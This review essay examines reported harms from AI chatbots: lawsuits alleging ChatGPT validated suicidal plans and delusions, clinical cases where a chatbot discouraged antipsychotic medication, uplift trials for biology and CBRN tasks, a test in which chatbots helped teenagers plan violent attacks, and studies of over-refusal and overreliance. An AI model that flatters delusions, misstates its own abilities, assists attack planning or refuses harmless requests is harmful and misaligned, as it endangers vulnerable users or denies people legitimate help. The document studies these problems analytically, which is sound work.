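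Other users have believed similar things. Adler mentions a man in distress who thought ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. Police shot him dead in April 2025. A chatbot's false statement about its own abilities may be especially dangerous in a crisis, because a person who believes help is coming has less reason to look for it elsewhere.

OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how it responds to people in distress. Brooks has sued OpenAI.

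### Adam Raine

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, a 16-year-old in California who killed himself earlier that year. Much less is public about this case than about Brooks's, and most of what is public comes from the two sides' lawyers.

According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He soon began telling it about suicidal thoughts, and in 2025 he asked about methods. His parents allege that ChatGPT validated these thoughts and helped him plan his death. Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from one of the groups representing the family, says the help continued into his final hours.

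The *First Amended Complaint* treats ChatGPT as a defective product, with claims that include defective design, failure to warn and negligence. The family also argues that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they say the company already had technology that blocked users who wanted copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

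OpenAI answered in court on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. Claims Journal (2025) reported OpenAI's argument that the full chat history shows that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had several serious risk factors for self-harm years before he used it. According to Thubron, the filing also says Adam told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at 11, that people he asked for help had ignored him, and that a higher dose of his medication had made his depression worse.

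If the figure of 100 referrals is right, ChatGPT repeatedly responded to signs of danger, and the conversations continued. This supports OpenAI's claim that its safeguards were working in some sense, but it also makes it harder to argue that nobody could have detected the danger. A user can ignore a suggestion to call a helpline and keep chatting, so the number of referrals is a poor measure of how much protection they gave.

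OpenAI also argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT, since under its terms users must not seek advice about self-harm or rely on the chatbot's output as their only source of truth. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Whatever the argument's legal merit, such terms do little to protect untrained users, many of whom will never read them, and a suicidal teenager is the kind of user least likely to be helped by a rule against seeking such advice.

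Outsiders can't easily judge the dispute about context. OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family's original complaint used selected portions of the chats, and that OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal. In a note added in December 2025, the company says that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

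### The other suits

On 3 February 2026, the Superior Court of California brought together 12 suits against OpenAI, including those of Brooks and the Raines (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The court paused all 12 suits until a coordinating judge took over.

By a hearing on 24 July, there were about two dozen suits. Plaintiffs' lawyers expected there to be 50 or more, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. The judge was only beginning to plan how the litigation would proceed, and it could last for years. The Raine suit was therefore still a long way from resolving what caused Adam's death.

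The complaints in the original request for coordination blame the same features of ChatGPT, such as its memory for intimate details, its human-like manner, its flattery and its constant availability. But the same law firms brought them, so some of the similarity comes from the lawyers. The rising number of suits is also a poor measure of how common the harm is, because publicity about one case leads other people to sue.

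A ruling that lets a suit continue doesn't endorse its claims. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed a suit on behalf of the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother and then himself. The complaint says that ChatGPT fed his belief that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* explains that OpenAI had objected because another suit, on behalf of the mother's estate, was already under way in state court. The judge decided only that both suits could proceed at the same time, partly because the causes of the two deaths may be separate questions.

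### Safeguards in long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, a statement that bears on both cases. In it, the company says that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages over a long time it might give an answer that violates the safeguards.

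OpenAI's admission is strong evidence that the problem exists, because it was against the company's interest and the company has the logs. It doesn't establish that this happened to Adam Raine. The growing transcript is a plausible cause of the general problem. After weeks of conversation, the model may be working from hundreds of its own warm and agreeable replies, and a refusal would differ sharply from them.

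Short tests can therefore give too favourable a picture. A tester who opens a new chat, types one alarming sentence and gets a hotline number has tested the safeguards where they work best, while the people at greatest risk may be having quite different conversations.

Danger can also build up without any single alarming message. In May 2026 OpenAI announced changes meant to help ChatGPT recognise risk that emerges over time (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). A lawsuit reported in October describes a possible example. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, say that in January 2026 he asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult, because he wanted to avoid anything harmful. They allege that over three months it led him from Marcus Aurelius to nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues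 OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), he asked ChatGPT directly on 30 March about ending his life, and he died 23 days later.

This is only the family's account. If it is accurate, the improvements OpenAI announced in October 2025 didn't prevent the death, which happened about three weeks before the changes of May 2026. A monitor that read one message at a time would also have had very little to flag when a boy asked about a Roman emperor.

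### What clinicians have seen

Unlike lawyers and journalists, doctors can examine a patient, look for other causes and follow the illness as it changes. Shah and Morrin (2026) give an unusually detailed report in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. Their patient, a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history, came to an emergency department after a week of strange behaviour. He had taken a large dose of psilocybin mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and had then slept about five hours in six nights. He believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected.

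He had also been talking to ChatGPT at length, and he later gave the doctors a transcript. It contained some sound advice, such as sleeping and not leaving his job without a plan. But when he asked whether he had "completed life", ChatGPT told him that his brain was "finally unboxed". It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed, and he cited a chatbot's advice when he declined the drug.

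At one point he asked what mania was. This was the correct diagnosis, so his question was a good opportunity for the conversation to change course. ChatGPT instead treated the question as evidence that he was well. It replied that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was checking in and wanted care, which was a strength.

The patient wrote that he had used AI reliably at home and at work for several years and had come to trust it as a source. This experience with ordinary tasks may have made him more vulnerable. He also noticed that a different language model, given the same prompt, suggested he speak to a doctor. As with Brooks and Gemini, the conversation may have differed as well as the model.

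Shah and Morrin's hospital put "no ChatGPT" in a patient's care plan, and over two weeks his sleep returned to normal and his grandiose ideas faded. But he was also taking olanzapine, getting help to sleep and staying off drugs, so the improvement can't be attributed to the ban.

Larger collections of cases are less detailed but suggest that the pattern isn't unique to him. Morrin and colleagues examined 17 cases from news articles published between April and June 2025. Some people believed they were having a spiritual awakening or had uncovered a hidden truth, some that the AI was sentient or god-like, and some that it loved them. In several cases, practical use gradually turned into fixation, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025). Journalists write about dramatic cases, so this sample can illustrate types of delusion but can't show how common each one is.

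In *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Danish researchers searched psychiatric notes in hospital records for mentions of chatbots, including misspellings such as "ChatGBT". They found 181 notes on 126 patients, and two researchers read them all. They judged that chatbot use had possibly harmed 38 patients, most often by worsening delusions (11 cases), according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*.

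Doctors don't routinely ask about chatbots, so they miss cases, and they are more likely to write about a chatbot when it seems to be causing trouble. The 30% figure therefore doesn't show how often chatbots harm the psychiatric patients who use them. The number of notes describing possible harm rose over time, which could reflect more harm, more use or more alert doctors.

### Whether the chatbot causes the illness

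Clinicians disagree about how much these cases prove. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the Danish researchers, suggested in 2023 that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. He now says they appear to contribute significantly to strengthening delusions, and that people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder should be cautious, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. The literature review *The Parallel Consultation*, however, says that "AI-associated psychosis" isn't an established diagnosis and that the existing evidence can't establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse.

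Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities combine with the chatbot's sycophancy and invented information. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, describe a loop in which user and chatbot reinforce each other. Both are hypotheses, and the Brooks transcript fits them well. But mania can also make people sleepless, talkative and full of ideas, and a chatbot is available at night when friends are not. Long conversations may therefore be an early symptom of the illness, which would be at least as good an explanation as the conversations causing it.

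The order of events helps a little in judging whether a chatbot caused a patient's illness. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who was already receiving treatment for psychosis when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot. The chatbot can't have started his illness, though it may have prolonged it. Aquilina's *Digital Echo Chambers* (2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, starting three months before she reached hospital. Its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. Her chatbot use came before her illness, but she also had a fever and fluctuating confusion, so her doctors investigated physical causes. Shah and Morrin think drugs were the more likely cause of their patient's illness and call any contribution from ChatGPT speculative.

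The evidence so far makes it more plausible that chatbots sometimes worsen delusions than that they create them in healthy people. In several cases, records show that a chatbot endorsed the belief as it grew. Brooks is the best candidate for a case in which a chatbot created the delusion, because he had no psychiatric history. But a first episode can come without warning, whether or not the person uses a chatbot.

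A single good transcript shows that a sequence of events can happen and that a product's safeguards don't always prevent it. But case reports can't show how often this happens, however many there are, because nobody collects the conversations in which a similar belief came up and faded.

It is even harder to establish what would have happened without the chatbot. Shah and Morrin's patient gave a chatbot's advice as a reason for refusing olanzapine, but he might have refused it anyway. He accepted the drug once he was on the ward, then refused it again weeks later, after his care team had restricted his use of chatbots.

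## Trials of whether a model lets novices do dangerous work

Trials of dangerous uses compare people who have a model with similar people who have only the internet. They measure uplift as the difference in what the two groups achieve. Case reports can't measure this difference because they don't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

A trial's result depends on who takes part. A virologist may gain little from a model's explanation because she already knows what it says, while someone who has never worked in a laboratory may not be able to follow it.

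A model's score on a biology test doesn't measure how much the model helps a novice. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models. But o3 was tested alone, on questions that experts had written in technical language. It didn't have to help a beginner who couldn't describe what had gone wrong, a difficulty many people had in the Oxford medical trial.

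Tests built around images chosen for scientific papers may also miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory results, so OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. These should be more realistic, but they still test the model without a novice using it.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of novices doing laboratory work. The study recruited 153 people around Boston, compared with ten at most in earlier hands-on studies. Participants had at most two weeks of experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects.

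The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Over 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, everyone worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they worked with can't reproduce on its own. Participants got a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but had to work out the steps themselves. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know who had used a model.

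The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks. In the group with models 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, an account by the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid accurately | 82% | 78% |
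| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference for growing cells came close, and it was significant among people who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%). People with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner.

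### Four people against five

The percentages for the main measure represent four people who finished with models and five who finished without them. Two more successes in the first group would have given it the higher success rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that people with models were 0.79 times as likely to finish as people without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from models cutting a novice's chance of finishing to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be to models more than doubling it. If models had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with so few successes would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

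The result is more informative about how hard the work was. Biologists and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with models and 12% of people without them would finish. That would have been about 21 people in the model group, but only four finished, which is far too few for the prediction to be right. The predicted ratio between the groups, a little over two to one, is still inside the confidence interval. So the experts clearly overestimated beginners, but it is much less certain that they overestimated how much models multiply a beginner's chances.

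The trial still influenced expert opinion. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the range of forecasters' estimates of biological risk narrowed notably after they saw the result. By then they had also seen each other's forecasts, which tends to make estimates converge whatever the evidence.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model after the trial. They estimated that access to an AI model makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at about 86%. This analysis deserves less weight than one planned in advance, but it uses much more of the data.

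Partial progress also favored the model group. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the model group than of the other group completed each of 21 steps. This could matter outside the trial, because someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen. It could also mean that models are better at getting people started than at helping with the parts that decide whether an experiment works.

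All participants, including those who would not get a model, first had four hours of training in using one. This made them better prepared than most untrained users in the field's other studies. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers, so refusals are unlikely to explain the small effect.

### Large gains on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published the same month, found much larger effects. Fifty-seven novices worked on biology questions and programming tasks that required only a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The main result was that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

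The 4.16 figure is an odds ratio. It is the odds of a right answer for novices with models, divided by the odds for novices without them. Accuracy rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. This is a large gain, but novices with models still got more than four in five answers wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the 4.16 figure as a multiple of accuracy.

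Some individual tests showed bigger differences. On questions about human pathogens, novices scored 41% with models and 10% without. On a virology test, they scored 28% with models and 5% without. Novices with models outscored experts who had the internet but no models, who scored 22%, but this comparison slightly favors the novices because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

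People with models did no better on one long virology task, scoring 53% against 58% for those without. The researchers had given every participant the scientific paper that the task was based on. They suspect that models helped less because participants only had to read the right source, not search for it. If so, some of the uplift elsewhere may have come from finding information quickly, an advantage that would shrink for anyone who already had the right paper.

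The design was weaker than the laboratory trial's. Ten people without a scientific background answered all the written questions, alternating between working with and without a model. The other 47 had scientific training and could program, and each typically did one coding task. Although the participants were novices in biology, a good number already knew how to use chatbots, and some had experience testing language models.

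The participants were also overconfident, though slightly less so with models. When they said they were completely certain of an answer, those with models were right about 45% of the time, and those without were right about 35% of the time.

### Why the two results differ

Both studies relied mostly on models from the first half of 2025, so newer models can't explain the gap. A simpler explanation is that knowing what to do is enough to answer a written question but not to complete an experiment, which can take days and fail because of one careless movement. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. A video shows how to hold an instrument and what healthy cells look like, which is hard to learn from text.

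The novices also may not have used the models as well as they could have. Four in ten never uploaded a photograph, even though the models could interpret images and might have identified problems the novices couldn't describe. But people who exchanged more text with the models, or sent more pictures, were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

Over the weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped them. People who know only a model's test results may easily share the second group's view.

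Hong and colleagues also noted that models frequently gave incorrect answers during the DNA task. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, later reviewed the model group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Their analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, suggests that the wrong advice mattered more than it had seemed to.

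Before assembling DNA by hand, participants had to choose the right materials, which they could do entirely on a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had made choices that could have worked. The original count was 56 because it included everyone who had requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested others and then used the wrong ones. Twelve people finished the task, which is 41% of the 29 and about double the hands-on success rate implied by the original count. That lower rate had made poor hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

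The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so correcting everyone's choices wouldn't necessarily have produced the same success rate. The analysis also covers only people in the model group. In that group 16% completed this task, compared with 18% of the internet group. Bad advice therefore seems to have offset any help the models gave, but it may not have left users worse off than a search engine would have.

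Whether the novices were held back mainly by poor manual skill or by bad advice still matters for policy. A better chatbot would help only a little with poor manual skill, but bad advice could disappear with the next model. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better, and they expect future trials to find more uplift. That prediction is reasonable, though the last set of predictions about this kind of work was badly wrong.

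METR, in a post by one of the trial's authors, says it's unclear whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect. Participants may have needed more time to learn how to use the models, and other companies may build tools that make the models more useful. But the trial supplied a laboratory, equipment and materials that a person acting alone would have to obtain, and participants never had to join the separate tasks into one continuous project.

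### Newer models

No research group appears to have published a completed hands-on trial of novices using 2026 models. The newest models in the Hong trial were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which participants received on days 28 and 35. Anyone who cites the trial as evidence that current models give novices little help in the laboratory is relying on models more than a year old.

Part of the problem is that such trials are slow. This one took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. METR says that four frontier models came out while it was running, and that companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using cheaper tests in between, but notes that this schedule makes sense only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result.

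A company can't do that with a model it has released for anyone to download. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes such a model. The company had novices write plans with Beam and found no material uplift, but the trial was small and the comparison group used another model. The trial therefore tested whether Beam adds to the danger from existing models, which is a sensible question for a company deciding on a release. It didn't test whether Beam adds to what novices can do with the internet alone. Reflection AI's own laboratory trials are still at an early stage.

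### People with some training

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology could gain more from a model than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. This is plausible, and it would fit the experiment in which medical students gained a great deal from a model. But in the Hong trial, previous biology experience didn't noticeably change the model's effect on growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. All the participants were novices, though, so their range of experience was narrow.

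Researchers at Amazon, which develops its own frontier models, studied people with a little training. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), participants wrote attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, some using a model and others an ordinary search engine. For all but the nuclear scenarios, participants had to have taken at least one relevant college course but not finished a degree in the subject. Specialists then rated the plans without knowing which group had written them.

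The specialists sometimes rated the instructions in the model-assisted plans as highly as an expert's, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only in the radiological field. Both can be true because people with a search engine may also have found good instructions. A company therefore shouldn't treat alarming output as proof of uplift, or assume the output was harmless because a trial didn't confirm uplift.

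The study measured uplift in two ways. One compared people who used a model from the start with people who had only a search engine. The other had people write a plan without a model and improve it with one the next day. Nobody spent a second day improving a plan without a model, so any gain in the second comparison could partly come from the extra time. Both comparisons assessed only written plans, and the laboratory trial gives good reason to doubt that many novices could carry one out.

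Developers publish their own conclusions in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks and accompany its release. For Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic tested biologists with PhD-level knowledge. They scored 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 with the internet alone, although reviewers did not consider even the best plans fully workable. Experts can therefore gain a lot from a model on written tasks. They also start much closer than beginners to being able to do the work, so the same gain may matter more for them.

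Evidence from companies about novices has generally been more limited. *LLM Novice Uplift* describes trials Anthropic ran for earlier Claude models, in which novices gained noticeably on a planning task. The result contributed to the company's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Earlier trials of this sort had as few as 8 to 10 participants. Results from so few people may justify caution, since the burden of unnecessary safeguards is modest compared with the harm they are meant to prevent, but they are not enough to estimate the size of the uplift.

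Different companies' conclusions are also hard to compare. Gupta and colleagues cite a review which found that no model report fully met a common standard for describing chemical and biological tests. The meaning of "no material uplift" can vary with who took part, what the comparison group was allowed to use and how large a difference the company counted as material. Companies also benefit from releasing their models, so outside trials carry extra weight even when they arrive late.

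### Low-skilled cybercrime

If the need for hands-on skill limits what novices can do in biology, cybercrime ought to be easier for them, because a computer can carry out most of the work. A novice who can't read code can still tell when a program doesn't work and ask for another version.

Anthropic's August 2025 threat intelligence report describes a criminal who used Claude to develop ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, and offered it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic concluded that this person depended on Claude and couldn't have built the working parts alone.

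This is evidence that a low-skilled person can obtain a usable criminal product, but it doesn't measure uplift. Anthropic judged the seller's ability from his activity, and nobody knows what he would have managed with a search engine, a hired programmer or a ready-made kit from another criminal. Threat reports also include only people whom a company caught. Skilled criminals may be better at hiding their activity, which would make the known cases less skilled on average than all cases.

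### What a plain request obtains

The trials mostly measured what people can do once a model agrees to help, but other tests check whether it will help at all. In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN to test ten popular chatbots using accounts that posed as 13-year-old boys. The 18 scenarios included school shootings, political assassinations and attacks on synagogues, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

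Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reports that Perplexity helped in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%, while only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. One DeepSeek reply, quoted by beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, included the words "Happy (and safe) shooting!" Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses and often pointed the supposed teenager to a crisis helpline.

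The result can't show uplift, because nobody compared the answers with what a search engine would have given the same boy. Some of the help may have been information that anyone could easily find. The companies have also replaced many of the models since. But there is still good reason for a chatbot to stop helping when the user is known to be 13 and there are signs of a planned attack, even if he could find the answer by searching.

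Some chatbots in the test also refused much more often than others during the same two months, so it is hard to argue that refusing was technically impossible. In the computer-based biology study, too, about 90% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. That figure includes people who didn't mention the subject, so it doesn't measure how often participants got past refusals.

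A chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of dangerous requests, so such a test can't show how often a model also refuses harmless ones. In Reflection AI's own tests, the model Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests but complied with only 81.5% of harmless ones. If the same rate held in ordinary use, nearly one in five legitimate questions would not get a proper answer.

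## Tests of interface design

A provider can change what users get from a model without changing the model. Researchers have tested many ways to do this, usually in 15- to 25-minute sessions on tasks with a known right answer, and often with people who already use AI regularly.

### Questions before the answer

Many people in the Oxford trial left out symptoms, so an obvious remedy is a chatbot that asks for them. In an invented example, the man with the rash writes that he has had it on his arm for three days and asks what it is.

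A chatbot that replies at once might list eczema, insect bites and an allergy to something he touched. It might suggest an antihistamine and tell him to see a doctor if the rash lasts another week. All of this is reasonable given what he wrote.

Another chatbot first asks whether he has a fever, whether he has started any new medicine in the past two months, and whether the rash is spreading. He replies that he has felt feverish since yesterday, started a gout medicine three weeks ago, and now has spots on his chest as well. The chatbot tells him to get medical help today, because these can be signs of a serious drug reaction. Both chatbots could be running on the same model. Their answers differ because this one asked for three facts that he knew but didn't think to mention.

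Three questions can still miss something. Neither chatbot would have found out about a tick bite on a country walk, for example. But in the Google Health trial, an assistant that gathered background did better than a plain chatbot, which suggests that asking helps with real health questions.

Asking users questions also has a drawback. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to make everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Half answered two questions about their preferences before they got a recommendation, and the others got one immediately. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. In the smart-lock task, for example, the lock had to be in place within a week, but a faulty recommendation was for one that took two weeks to arrive.

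People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group, and spent less time reading each recommendation (55 seconds against 81). They accepted more of the correct ones too (76% against 61%), which is partly good, because those recommendations did fit their preferences better.

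People accepted 60% of recommendations with a fault related to something the chatbot had asked about, and 43% of those with a fault elsewhere. For example, they more often overlooked that the lock would arrive late if the chatbot had asked who would install it. They may have taken the question as a sign that the chatbot had dealt with the whole subject. The requirements stayed on the screen throughout, so forgetting them can't explain much of this.

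The man with the rash might likewise be less inclined to check what a chatbot says about his medicine if it has asked him about it first. But Zheng and colleagues gave both groups the same number of planted faults, so they didn't measure how many mistakes the questions would have prevented. Asking questions probably prevents more harm than it causes in medical advice, where so much goes wrong because of missing details, but this is a guess until someone runs the experiment with symptoms.

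### Wording that admits doubt

A chatbot can also say when it is unsure. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from an invented AI search engine that was right on four questions and wrong on four. For one group, half the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

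| Group | Correct answers | Wish to use the system (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without expressions of doubt | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI answers, half with first-person doubt | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI answers, half with impersonal doubt | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 74.2% | – |

The first-person phrase clearly helped. The smaller gain from the impersonal phrase could be due to chance. People without AI did as well as any other group and finished faster than the group that saw plain AI answers. This is less surprising given that the AI was wrong half the time.

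The researchers added the expressions of doubt at random, so the phrases didn't indicate which answers were wrong. The phrases seem to have made people more careful in general. The group that saw first-person doubt did almost as well on answers without the phrase (73.6%) as on answers with it (75.7%). General caution helps when a system is wrong half the time. With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, the same phrase added at random might lead people to reject more correct answers than wrong ones.

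Users also liked the more helpful version less. One participant found it "very non-committal" and felt unable to trust it. Asking people which design they wanted to use would have led a company to pick a worse one.

Small differences in how a chatbot words an answer can greatly change how often people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, a 2024 paper on how models express uncertainty, people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". They relied on 68% of answers that began with the neutral "I would answer it's". All the published percentages are multiples of four, so each may be based on only about 25 judgements.

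Such phrases help people tell good answers from bad ones only if the chatbot expresses doubt when it is more likely to be wrong. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that how confident models sound often doesn't match how accurate they are.

More detailed displays of uncertainty haven't solved the problem. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people similar medical questions. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, others a score for each step of the reasoning, and others the uncertain words shaded red. None of the displays improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group.

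The shading made people agree with the AI more often, 73% of the time compared with 67% for people who saw no uncertainty information. People who saw a score for each step clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56%, and also searched the web less. They may have felt that the scores made checking unnecessary. The scores were probably a poor substitute for looking something up, because they came from the model itself and models tend to be overconfident.

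### Sources and explanations

Links to sources give people a way to check an answer, and explanations show them the reasoning. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested both with 308 US adults, who answered factual questions that most people get wrong:

| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
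| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People shown only an answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, probably because the researchers had picked questions with surprising answers, so people would often have guessed the wrong one. Adding only sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation increased agreement with both right and wrong answers.

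Even with sources, people accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers, and they opened a link on only about 28% of the questions. The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Sources also made people more confident when the answer was wrong, so a chatbot that cites a nonexistent article could seem more credible to people who don't click. Checking also takes time, and people with sources spent about half a minute longer per question on wrong answers without an explanation.

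The explanations were most useful when they visibly contradicted themselves, because people could then see the problem without knowing the subject. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two thirds, but gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half.

This fits five studies with 731 people, cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. For most patients, checking an explanation of why a rash is probably eczema would take no less effort than diagnosing the rash alone.

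### Making people think first

Designers can also interrupt people before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*. People looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested what to replace and was right 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used versions designed to make them think first, for example by delaying the suggestion while they formed their own idea. The analysis covered 199 people.

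When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, people who were shown its suggestion from the start followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those who had to think first. The first group found the right ingredient in 8% of these cases and the second in 27%, while people who did the task without any AI found it in 49%. Making people think first therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the AI's mistakes. Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, people did about equally well with the two kinds of design.

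People found the interrupting versions more complex. Those who trusted their version more, or were keener to use it, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. With the interrupting versions, the share of people who got the whole task right despite a wrong suggestion rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy hard thinking. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Such a design may therefore give the least help to the people who most need prompting to think.

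The experiment used short suggestions, but chatbots now write long documents and often begin with a plan. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review such a plan and the finished draft. Before judging the draft, some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to say how the result would change if a step were different, and some did both. A control group got no questions. Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the task more tiring, but users thought the "what if" questions were more helpful.

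Extra effort alone doesn't ensure that users catch more mistakes. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) tested six obstacles with 24 people doing short writing tasks. One version hid the reply unless the user held down the keys 1, 2, 9 and 0 together, another answered only with questions, and another made people draft their own reply first. All six made the work slower and more demanding, and made people feel that the text was more their own. Effects on memory were mixed. A feeling of ownership has some value to a writer, but it doesn't show that anyone caught more mistakes. Some obstacles also shifted attention from the task to the interface, and holding down four keys was probably one of them.

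Most of these designs have a better record against wrong answers in one-off tasks than against slower kinds of influence. *AI Watchdog* reports no known test of forced thinking as a defence against manipulative design in longer conversations.

### Warnings and a less human manner

The simplest and most common safeguard is a line on the screen saying that the chatbot can make mistakes. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which statements about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust. But a permanent warning appears under right and wrong answers alike, and people presumably stop noticing it.

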